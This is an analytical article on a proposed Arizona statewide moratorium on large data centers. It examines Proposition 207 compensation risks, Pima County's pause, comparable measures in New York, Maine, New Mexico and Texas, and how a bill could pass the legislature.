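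West Buckeye Road LP, a Texas developer that bought industrial land in Phoenix in 2021, is suing the city for more than $54 million over 70 acres. In October, a judge rejected its claim that the city's ordinance itself entitled it to compensation, but let its Proposition 207 claim continue. The judge set a hearing for 17 November at which Phoenix would have to show that its rules protect public health, according to KJZZ's *Court* (2026). There seems to have been no ruling by 6 December.

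West Buckeye estimates that meeting the new standards would cost at least $9 million, a sixth of the loss it claims. The other $45 million may still be a real loss, because requiring a special permit also lets the city refuse the project, and a buyer would pay less for land that might never get a permit. But the company will have to justify that amount, and a judge could agree that the ordinance reduced the land's value but award much less than the company claims.

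Jordan Rose, a land use attorney, told the *Star* that cities could still regulate height, noise, parking and some aspects of appearance without facing a Proposition 207 claim. That may be too optimistic about noise, since West Buckeye's complaint includes the cost of soundproofing panels.

TMR Investors sued Marana, a town northwest of Tucson, for $350 million over the summer, claiming that the town's data center rules had lowered the value of 93 acres. The claim comes to about $3.8 million an acre, nearly five times what West Buckeye is seeking per acre.

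The town's lawyers negotiated a deal to end the suit. The Arizona Daily Star's *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception* reported that TMR would not need a rezoning, but any data center would still have to meet most of the town's standards. TMR would also offset the groundwater it used, pay $4 million for public infrastructure and give 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery. The deal shows that a government can get something in return for a waiver.

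Councilmember Jackie McGuire objected that the deal would lock in Marana's current rules even if data centers later proved more harmful than expected. She also thought that credits and fees would not help neighbors whose wells ran dry. An amendment to apply future rules did not save the deal, which failed in a 3–3 tie. The council postponed its decision until 15 December.

### Pima County's moratorium

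Pima County's supervisors voted 3–2 on 22 September to stop new data centers in unincorporated areas for 120 days, as the Arizona Daily Star's *Pima County pauses new data center developments* reported. The county wanted time to rewrite its zoning rules. Officials said that without the pause, a developer could build on some industrial land without a public hearing or a supervisors' vote, according to KJZZ's *Pima County hears public input on proposed data center rules* (2026).

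The board weakened the measure just before passing it. After more than an hour in closed session with the county attorney, it exempted every project whose developer had already applied for a permit. That let Project Blue and Project Gravel continue. They were the only data centers the county said it was discussing with developers. Ferguson (2026), in *A moratorium for no one*, guessed that the board had received a legal threat. Supervisor Rex Scott, who voted no, confirmed only that the county attorney's advice had guided his vote.

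The Arizona Legislature's *11-833. Standards for enactment of moratorium; land development; limitations; definitions* lets counties impose a moratorium for only two reasons. One is a shortage of water, sewers or streets. The other is a "compelling need", which means "a clear and imminent danger to the health and safety of the public". The statute links that need to public facilities such as police and fire stations, so it does not fit data centers well. Electricity is not on the statute's list of essential facilities, so a county worried about power would have to show a compelling need. Justia lists a separate moratorium statute for cities.

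Pima County justified its pause mainly on health grounds. Its resolution said that data centers produce "imminent negative public health impacts". The Arizona Daily Star's *County to revisit data center NDA policies, environmental reviews* reported that the county's Board of Health had unanimously recommended the pause in August to "prevent irrevocable public harm", a phrase that closely follows the statute. Gongora's *Pima County halts new data center permits for 120 days* reported that county leaders also mentioned water and electricity.

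The evidence came from a county review of existing research. As Steller noted, it listed local heat, noise, light and air pollution as possible harms and warned that they could worsen the heart and lung problems already common in the county. But the review said it was not a formal health assessment and that "direct, empirical evidence" was lacking. The county's health director, Theresa Cullen, said that studies of people living near data centers largely did not exist yet.

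That is a reasonable basis for caution but a weak one for claiming a "clear and imminent danger". A judge in Imperial County, California, found that a similar moratorium there lacked enough evidence of an immediate threat (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*). Oregon's moratorium law uses some of the same terms as Arizona's, and under it a county cannot show a compelling need if it believes that zoning rules could address the harm (State of Oregon, *Moratoria*). Pima County is writing such rules now, though it could argue that its existing rules are inadequate until the new ones are finished. Neither the California ruling nor the Oregon law binds an Arizona court.

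Jon Riches, a vice president of the Goldwater Institute, told the *Star* that he had seen no moratorium "this draconian" anywhere in Arizona. He argued that the county had not shown a compelling need and could owe landowners compensation. The institute plans to represent owners affected by the pause.

Supervisor Jennifer Allen replied that the pause kept projects from slipping "under the wire" before the new rules were ready. She described three "release valves": developers could apply for a waiver, sue, or wait for the pause to end.

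Landowners have limited ways to get relief from the moratorium. To get a waiver, an owner must already have a protected right to develop the land or offer to pay for the missing public facilities. Many owners with protected rights had probably applied for permits already, so the pause would not affect them. The statute gives owners only 30 days to challenge a county moratorium, and that deadline passed on 22 October.

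But Riches's warning about compensation also looks weak for a pause this short. An owner can sue under Proposition 207 only if the law still applies more than 90 days after the owner's demand. The pause should end around 20 January, so only owners who sent a demand before about 22 October could meet that condition, unless the supervisors extend the pause.

The permanent rules are a bigger risk for the county. Its planners have proposed confining data centers larger than 25 acres to a zoning category that covers about 2.3% of county land. Developers there would still need two public hearings and the supervisors' approval. Owners of other industrial land could claim that they had permanently lost a right. Scott, who opposed the moratorium, supports writing new rules. The supervisors expect to vote on the proposed rules this month.

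### Would a temporary halt lower land values?

The legislature would not have to meet the standards for county moratoriums, but it would be subject to Proposition 207. The proposition defines land use laws to include state statutes and makes no exception for temporary ones. No Arizona court appears to have decided how to measure the loss from a temporary halt.

Because the law measures the loss on the day of enactment, its size depends on what buyers expect that day. The table uses the same 80 acres, worth $60 million for a data center and $20 million for warehouses. It assumes buyers want a 10% annual return while they wait, and it ignores any rent the land could earn.

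| What the law does (invented example) | What a buyer would pay | Owner's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $60 million | None |
| Stops data centers for 120 days | $58.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Stops them for two years, after which building is certain to resume | $49.6 million | $10.4 million |
| Stops them for two years, with an even chance of a permanent ban afterward | $33.1 million | $26.9 million |
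| Bans them permanently | $20 million | $40 million |

Uncertainty about what follows the halt could cost owners more than the delay itself. This is a weakness in Mayes's proposal because nobody knows what the state's plan would allow. Supporters can make it worse by describing a pause as a step toward a permanent ban, as Reed Spurling of the No Desert Data Center Coalition did when welcoming Pima County's. If legislators said the same about a statewide halt, owners could quote them to show that buyers had good reason to expect more than a delay.

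Ending the halt early would not necessarily save the state money, because an owner who had already sued could argue that compensation should still be based on the loss on the day of enactment. Even a few successful claims could be expensive. West Buckeye's demand alone is nearly as large as the estimated $57 million saving from the tax-break freeze.

Federal law is much more permissive of temporary halts. The US Constitution requires compensation when a government takes private property, but in *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. It reasoned that land regains its value once a halt ends, and that courts should consider all the circumstances of each case. *Land Use Moratoria*, a chapter in a law book, says these include what the owner could reasonably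 have expected and how much time officials need for planning. The Court did suggest that a halt longer than a year might deserve special skepticism.

Mayes's stated purpose, to give the state time to plan, fits that test. But Proposition 207 adds to owners' federal rights, so the state could win under the US Constitution and still have to pay under its own law. The Court's point about land regaining its value would also be hard to apply to a law that measures the loss on the first day.

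### Which owners have a right to lose

Proposition 207 protects "existing rights", which probably excludes many of the projects a moratorium would stop. If a county zoned land for farming before 2006 and has never allowed data centers there, the owner can only hope that the county will allow them later. That possibility can be worth a lot, because speculators pay more for farmland near a power line, and a moratorium could lower the price. But the owner would lose a chance to get permission rather than permission they already had, and how an Arizona court would treat such an owner seems unsettled.

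An owner whose zoning already allows data centers has a much stronger claim, even before applying for a permit. But it can be unclear whether zoning allows them, as it was under Phoenix's old rules. A landowner could argue that the city's informal interpretation gave owners of all industrial parcels a right to build data centers there. The city could answer that an informal interpretation doesn't create a right, particularly since its rules never listed data centers as a permitted use.

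SpaceX has no right to build near Willcox until Cochise County approves its permit. If the county does so on 9 December and a moratorium passes in the spring, SpaceX could argue that the state had taken away a right it already held, provided it owned the land before the moratorium became law. That possibility gives Mayes a stronger reason to want a delay than any in her letter to the county.

The waivers in Phoenix restored the owners' right to build without a special permit. A state moratorium would take that right away again, and the owners could then demand compensation from the state.

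A moratorium would therefore cost least where local officials can still reject data centers, as they did in Tucson and Eloy. It would make the most difference in places like Cochise County, where officials seem inclined to approve them. Stopping projects that already have permission would be expensive unless the state could use an exemption.

### Do power and water shortages threaten health and safety?

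Legislators could not get the health and safety exemption merely by writing those words into the bill. Sedona's 2008 ordinance against short-term rentals mentioned the safety of residents, but in *Sedona Grand v. Sedona* (2012), the Arizona Court of Appeals held that a government must prove that protecting health and safety was a law's "principal purpose". The court noted that the ordinance also cited the town's character, which has nothing to do with health.

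The judges accepted that some laws need no further proof. Their examples were a ban on garbage piles that attract rats and a rule to control floodwater, where anyone can see the danger.

A power shortage could come close to that. A long blackout during a Phoenix heat wave would kill people, and the state could cite its utilities' low reserves this summer. But it would have to show that the moratorium was mainly meant to prevent blackouts. Mayes's first reason in August was rising power bills, which are an economic harm. A halt that also covered small data centers, or campuses that would generate all their own power, would look less like a safety measure.

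The strength of the water argument depends on the place. In a small rural basin, a large new user could dry up household wells, which has a clear link to health. The argument is much weaker around Phoenix, where data centers use little of the water. A judge might accept the exemption for one basin and reject it for the whole state.

The West Buckeye case may be an early sign of how a judge will view health claims about data centers, though a trial court's ruling would not bind other judges. The City of Phoenix announced its 2025 rules as a way to "safeguard health and safety", but its staff report described the intent as creating "a regulatory framework", including design guidelines, which sounds more like ordinary zoning. Jason Morris, an attorney for some of the Phoenix claimants, told the *Star* that Proposition 207 had not been tested much in court but had still made cities wary of large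 zoning changes.

### Why the legislature can't exempt itself

Under Proposition 105, a 1998 amendment to Arizona's constitution, the legislature cannot repeal a law that voters approved. It can change one only with a three-fourths vote in each chamber, and only if the change furthers the law's purpose. The same rules apply to a new law that would override part of a voter-approved law, so legislators could not avoid these limits by putting an exemption in the moratorium bill.

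Democrats would need 23 senators and 45 representatives to pass an exemption, and they will have 20 and 37. Even with enough Republican help, an exemption would probably fail the second requirement, because Proposition 207 is meant to protect owners from uncompensated losses and an exemption would allow them. Senator John Kavanagh sponsored the Arizona Legislature's *private property rights; limitation* (2018), a bill to amend the compensation section. Its first line made the change subject to these constitutional limits.

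The moratorium would need only a simple majority because it would not change Proposition 207, but the state would remain open to claims under that law. Legislators could also ask voters to approve an exemption, but the next general election is in November 2028. Until then, they could reduce the cost of claims only through the terms of the moratorium. They could perhaps restrict new power connections, since Proposition 207 does not cover laws that "do not directly regulate an owner's land".

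## What a bill would have to say, and how it could pass

Nobody had published a moratorium bill for Arizona by 6 December, so its most important terms are undecided. When Attorney General Mayes called for a pause in August, her office did not specify the minimum size of data center it would cover, how long it would last or any exemptions. Democrats will have enough votes to pass an ordinary bill on their own, but Governor Hobbs could veto it. Even if she signed it, it would probably not take effect until about September 2027.

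Other states have already made these choices. The Rockefeller Institute (2026) counted 14 states that had considered moratorium bills by June, and the governors of New York and Texas have since ordered pauses. The table compares some of these measures.

| Measure | Size covered | What it stops | When it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York order | 50 megawatts or more | Some state environmental permits | When the state finishes a study | In force since 14 July |
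| New York bill | 20 megawatts or more | State permits | After one year | Passed; awaiting the governor |
| Maine bill | More than 20 megawatts | New data centers | November 2027 | Vetoed 24 April |
| New Mexico proposal | "Large-scale", not yet defined | New data centers | Perhaps after 18 months | Being drafted |
| Michigan bills | Any size | Local and utility commission approvals | April 2027 | Introduced, as of June |
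| Texas grid pause | 75 megawatts or more | Approvals to start drawing power | No fixed date | Apparently still in force in late November |
| Texas permit pause | No size reported | State environmental permits | When the grid operator finishes an audit | Lasted eight weeks |

### New York's order and the bill behind it

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, said in May that she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium", according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026). The legislature passed a moratorium bill on 4 June. Hochul issued a weaker pause by order on 14 July instead of signing it. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) reported that her staff said an order was faster and the bill raised complicated questions they still wanted to negotiate. She has until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill.

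Under the order, the state's environmental agency must set aside applications for discretionary permits (those it can choose to refuse) unless it had already judged them complete. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) notes that local governments can still issue their own permits, and that a project needing only routine state registrations can go ahead. The pause ends when another agency finishes a study of data centers' effects on energy, water, air and noise. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order has no fixed deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

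The bill would also create new electricity and water rates for large data centers, require public hearings and make data centers produce their own energy. But its timing looks badly designed. According to the Rockefeller Institute, the state's report on data centers would be due no sooner than 18 months after the bill became law, but the pause would last only 12 months, so building could resume at least six months before lawmakers had the findings.

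The order has been in place for less than five months, which is too short a time to show whether it has lowered anyone's bills or driven investment away. Hochul said the state had 30 applications pending, but it is unclear how many were incomplete and so had to stop. The head of Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Meta and OpenAI, called her approach moderate and preferred it to the legislature's bill. Because the bill was stricter, that preference doesn't mean the industry wanted a pause.

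New York is also using its pause to decide what communities should get in return for accepting data centers. It has suggested $1 million in local benefits for each megawatt of demand, according to Greenberg Traurig's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). At that rate, SpaceX would owe $6 billion if its campus near Willcox reached full size.

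### Maine's veto and New Mexico's plan

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. She said she supported a temporary halt and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a project under way at a former mill in Jay. Arizona's sponsors could avoid a veto by asking Hobbs early which projects she would want to spare. They would have to write any exemption in general terms, because Arizona's constitution restricts special laws for one company or place.

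New Mexico is a closer comparison, since its Democrats will also take up a moratorium in January. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has promised to pause new large-scale data centers by executive order on her first day in office, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). The pause would last until the state adopts "clear and transparent accountability measures". Legislators are separately drafting a moratorium of perhaps 18 months and a bill with permanent rules on energy, water and local hiring.

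An 18-month moratorium under one bill might end before the rules in the other take effect. Kristina Ortez, who is helping to draft the rules, said they could take 18 to 24 months to implement. Eleanor Chávez, one of the moratorium's sponsors, was still asking experts how long the state would need to gather data.

Another sponsor, Micaela Lara Cadena, worries about the support her idea has gained. Colleagues told her in July that it was "dead on arrival", but some legislators who backed Project Jupiter, a 1,400-acre AI campus in the south of the state, now favor a pause. She suspects they want to weaken the rules that follow. Supporters of a moratorium in Arizona face a similar risk, because legislators could vote for a short, popular halt and then lose interest in the harder work of regulation.

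### Which data centers to cover

The thresholds in this year's bills ranged from 1 megawatt in Virginia to 100 in Minnesota, Oklahoma, Vermont and Wisconsin, and several bills had none. Arizona's incoming leaders have already backed bills with thresholds. Sundareshan's 2026 bill on electricity costs used 50 megawatts, and the House bill that De Los Santos co-sponsored used 100. Either threshold would cover SpaceX, Project Blue and the Ahwatukee campus.

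Any threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Davis Polk has already advised clients in New York to consider whether they can restructure their projects to use less than 50 megawatts. The law would still reduce demand if developers built smaller projects, but not if they only divided a campus on paper. New York's order deals with this by counting facilities on the same or adjoining sites together. Arizona would need similar wording, because its tax-break law lets an owner treat buildings on one site as separate data centers.

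Lawmakers could instead try to cover only AI data centers, but the sponsors of New Mexico's proposed moratorium have struggled to define them. KANW's *New Mexico Democratic lawmakers discuss possibilities for proposed statewide data center moratorium* (2026) reported that when a Republican colleague pointed out that people's photos have to be stored somewhere, the sponsors replied that cloud storage often needs much less energy than the largest AI data centers. A limit in megawatts makes roughly the same distinction and is easier to enforce than a limit based on use, because an owner can change what the computers do after they are installed.

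A power threshold protects water less well. A 40-megawatt data center could be exempt from a halt with a 50-megawatt threshold even if it pumped heavily from a small rural basin. To protect wells, a drafter could add a second threshold for water use, measured in acre-feet.

New York exempts facilities used mainly for medical care, education, research or manufacturing. The manufacturing exemption would be useful in Arizona, where chip factories need their own computers. Lawmakers could add an exemption for the military. They would also have to decide whether to cover expansions, as New York's order does. If an Arizona bill left them out, companies could keep adding buildings to existing campuses, as many of the 107 projects with new tax approvals may do.

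### Which step to stop, and for whom

A moratorium on state environmental permits, which New York chose, would work poorly in Arizona because local governments make most of the important decisions about where and what to build. Michigan's bills are a better model because they would stop approvals by both local governments and the state's utility commission. In Arizona, that would cover rezoning, building permits and electricity contracts. An Arizona bill would also have to name Salt River Project, because the Corporation Commission does not review that utility's contracts in the same way.

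Stopping only new grid connections would be simpler, and it might avoid some Proposition 207 claims. Texas tried this on 3 August, when its grid operator, ERCOT, paused approvals to supply power to data centers of 75 megawatts or more after Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit. About 300 large data centers could face delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026), but the directive didn't cover many others.

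A connection halt would still let developers build data centers with their own power plants. The developers of Project Eagle near Glendale already plan to do this. If the halt pushed others to do the same, neighbors could face more noise and exhaust than if those data centers had used the grid.

Texas shows one good use for a pause, which is sorting serious projects from speculative ones. By August, projects in ERCOT's queue had asked for more than 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record peak. In September, ERCOT put 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded another 373 projects, totaling 302.2 gigawatts, from its first group study, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Arizona's utilities also have requests far beyond what anyone expects them to serve. A bill could require them to sort those requests during the halt, which would give the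 state a much better estimate of the power it needs. The legislature or the Corporation Commission could also order this without a halt.

For projects already under way, the cutoff could depend on whether a developer has applied, filed a complete application, received a permit or started building. Pima County only required that the developer had applied. New York required a complete application, so developers gained nothing by rushing in unfinished ones. New York's rule seems a reasonable compromise for Arizona, since stopping projects that already have permits would invite legal claims.

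### What should end the halt

Bills in other states have tied the end of a moratorium to a date, an event, or both. Maine's bill named the month its moratorium would end. South Carolina's moratorium would have lasted until the legislature adopted a "comprehensive oversight framework", which is close to Mayes's idea of waiting for a plan. Virginia's would have ended when utilities had met all connection requests or in July 2028.

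A fixed end date would reassure developers and limit landowners' losses, but the state might not have finished its rules by then. If the halt instead lasts until a plan is finished, officials can prolong it by working slowly or end it early by deciding they have done enough. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) reported that Governor Abbott ordered Texas's environmental agency on 21 September to stop issuing permits until ERCOT completed its audit. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November, after Abbott's office said ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, although the full findings were not due until 10 December.

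Arizona could end the halt when a plan takes effect or after a fixed period, such as 18 months, whichever comes first. The bill would also have to specify who writes the plan and what it must contain. No single Arizona office could write all of it, since different bodies oversee groundwater, the private utilities and Salt River Project. Unless the bill put one of them in charge and set a deadline, each could reasonably wait for the others.

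### Could Hobbs order a pause herself?

Hobbs could try to copy Hochul, who paused permits from an agency she controls. But an order would accomplish less in Arizona, because Hobbs has no direct control over the cities and counties that approve construction or over the elected Corporation Commission.

She does oversee the state departments of environmental quality and transportation. SpaceX still needs approvals from both, so an order to withhold them might delay the Willcox campus. It would have less effect around Phoenix, where Maricopa County issues its own air permits. Developers could also sue, arguing that state law requires the departments to decide on applications that meet the rules. It is unclear how an Arizona court would rule.

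Hobbs has shown no interest in such an order. She could change her mind, as Hochul did within two months, but Hochul was running for re-election and made the pause a central part of her campaign. Hobbs has just won a second term without a pause.

### The votes in the legislature

Democrats will hold 37 of the 60 House seats and 20 of the 30 Senate seats, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Hobbs says Ariz. voters endorsed Democratic policies in mandate*. A recount in the closest race, which ended in early December, could not change those totals because both candidates were Republicans, according to Focal News' *Judge Unseals Recount Results in Arizona's Closest 2026 Legislative Race* (2026).

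An ordinary bill needs 31 votes in the House and 16 in the Senate. If every Republican voted no, a moratorium could still pass without the votes of six House Democrats and four Senate Democrats. That margin may be less comfortable for a moratorium than for most Democratic bills, because Democrats disagree about it and some represent districts that Republicans held until this year.

The bill would first have to reach the floor. Committee chairs control which bills get a hearing, and Republican chairs rarely used that power to help Democrats, according to *What happens next?* (Ludden, 2026). De Los Santos called that practice "shameful" in September and said Democrats should not copy it. If he holds to that position, committees will also hear Republican alternatives to a moratorium.

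In the House, he must also decide whether to keep the majority-of-the-majority rule, under which the speaker schedules a vote only on bills that most of the majority party supports. He told ABC15 that Democrats would "get to an answer on that". With 37 Democrats, the rule would require 19 to support a bill before it could reach the floor.

The rule might help supporters of a moratorium more than it hurts them. A moratorium backed by fewer than 19 Democrats would need at least 13 Republican votes, so it would have little chance anyway. But without the rule, 18 Democrats and 13 Republicans could pass a weak regulatory bill that most Democrats opposed. The rule would let them insist on a stronger one.

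Courtney Coolidge of the Arizona Chamber told Arizona Capitol Times in September that she did not expect the moratorium to happen. Democrats have since won the legislature, but the governor who opposed the moratorium then is still in office.

### Hobbs's veto

If Hobbs vetoed an ordinary bill, overriding her would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 20 senators and 40 representatives. Every Democrat in both chambers and three House Republicans would have to vote against a Democratic governor. That is very unlikely, so in practice an ordinary moratorium bill needs Hobbs's consent.

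Hobbs would not have to sign the bill, though. Under the state constitution, a bill becomes law if the governor does not veto it within five days, not counting Sundays, or within ten days if the legislature has adjourned. She could therefore let a narrow moratorium become law without endorsing it, which might suit her if legislators added the rules she wants on water and electricity costs.

Democrats could also avoid the governor's veto by sending a moratorium directly to voters, which takes only a simple majority in each chamber. But voters would not decide until November 2028, and developers could keep applying until then.

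### When a law would take effect

An ordinary Arizona law cannot take effect until 90 days after the end of the legislative session in which it passed. *Legislative authority; initiative and referendum*, a section of the state constitution, sets this waiting period, which gives opponents time to petition for a public vote. A bill that Hobbs signed in February would therefore take effect no sooner than one she signed in June of the same session.

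An emergency act takes effect at once, and opponents cannot petition for a referendum on it. It must explain in a separate section why it can't wait, and it needs two-thirds of each chamber and the governor's approval. Overriding a veto takes three-fourths of each chamber. KJZZ's *How Arizona Democrats won legislative seats, even in deep red districts* (2026) noted that Democrats have a supermajority only in the Senate, with no votes to spare. In the House they would need three Republican votes.

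The regular session opens on 11 January. The table shows when a moratorium could take effect, depending on how it passes. The closing and signing dates are examples.

| How the moratorium passes | When it would take effect |
|---|---|
| Emergency act, signed 1 March | 1 March 2027 |
| Ordinary act in a special session that closes 29 January | End of April 2027 |
| Ordinary act, regular session closes 30 April | End of July 2027 |
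| Ordinary act, regular session closes 30 June | End of September 2027 |
| Ordinary act, but opponents force a public vote | After the November 2028 election, if voters approve |

An ordinary act would most likely take effect in September, since Hobbs and the legislature did not finish this year's budget until June. Developers would then have more than eight months after the session opens to apply for zoning and permits. The rush before the tax-break freeze took only 17 days. The delay would also help SpaceX, which could have most of its remaining approvals by the fall if Cochise County approves the project this month.

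A special session is an underappreciated option. Hobbs could call one in January, limit it to data centers and start the 90-day clock as soon as it closed, without needing any Republican votes. But she would have to want a moratorium enough to hurry it. Otherwise, supporters would have to rely on an earlier cutoff date in the bill to discourage a rush, and accept the risk of lawsuits.

### A public vote

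Opponents could put an ordinary act on hold by collecting signatures equal to 5% of the votes cast for governor in November. They would have to do so within 90 days of the end of the session. If 2.6 million people voted, they would need 130,000 signatures. Data center companies could easily afford such a campaign, and it would delay the moratorium until the vote in November 2028, even if they lost.

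If the bill stopped data centers until the end of 2028, a successful petition would cut the halt to only a few weeks. A drafter could avoid this by making the halt last 18 months from the day the law takes effect.

A petition would also be risky for the industry. Polls suggest that voters might well approve a temporary halt, and legislators would then face the same limits on changing it as they do with Proposition 207. If the measure had no end date and the state never finished its plan, even a later legislature that wanted data centers could find the halt very hard to lift. A fixed end date would protect developers as well as the state.

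### Could Washington override it?

Federal policy probably would not stop an Arizona moratorium in 2027. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to limit state laws on AI. It created a task force to challenge some of them in court and required his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override others. But under the order, the draft should not override state laws on data center infrastructure, except for general permitting reforms.

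The exception could matter if Congress passed a law limiting how long states and cities can take to approve large construction projects. An executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have pushed the other way, proposing a national pause on new data centers earlier this year. New York's order was still in force in late October, more than three months after Hochul signed it.

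Developers could also argue in federal court that a moratorium interferes with trade between states. That case would be hard to win if the law treated Arizona and out-of-state companies alike, but easier if legislators wrote the bill to spare local companies or said publicly that they wanted to keep out-of-state ones away.
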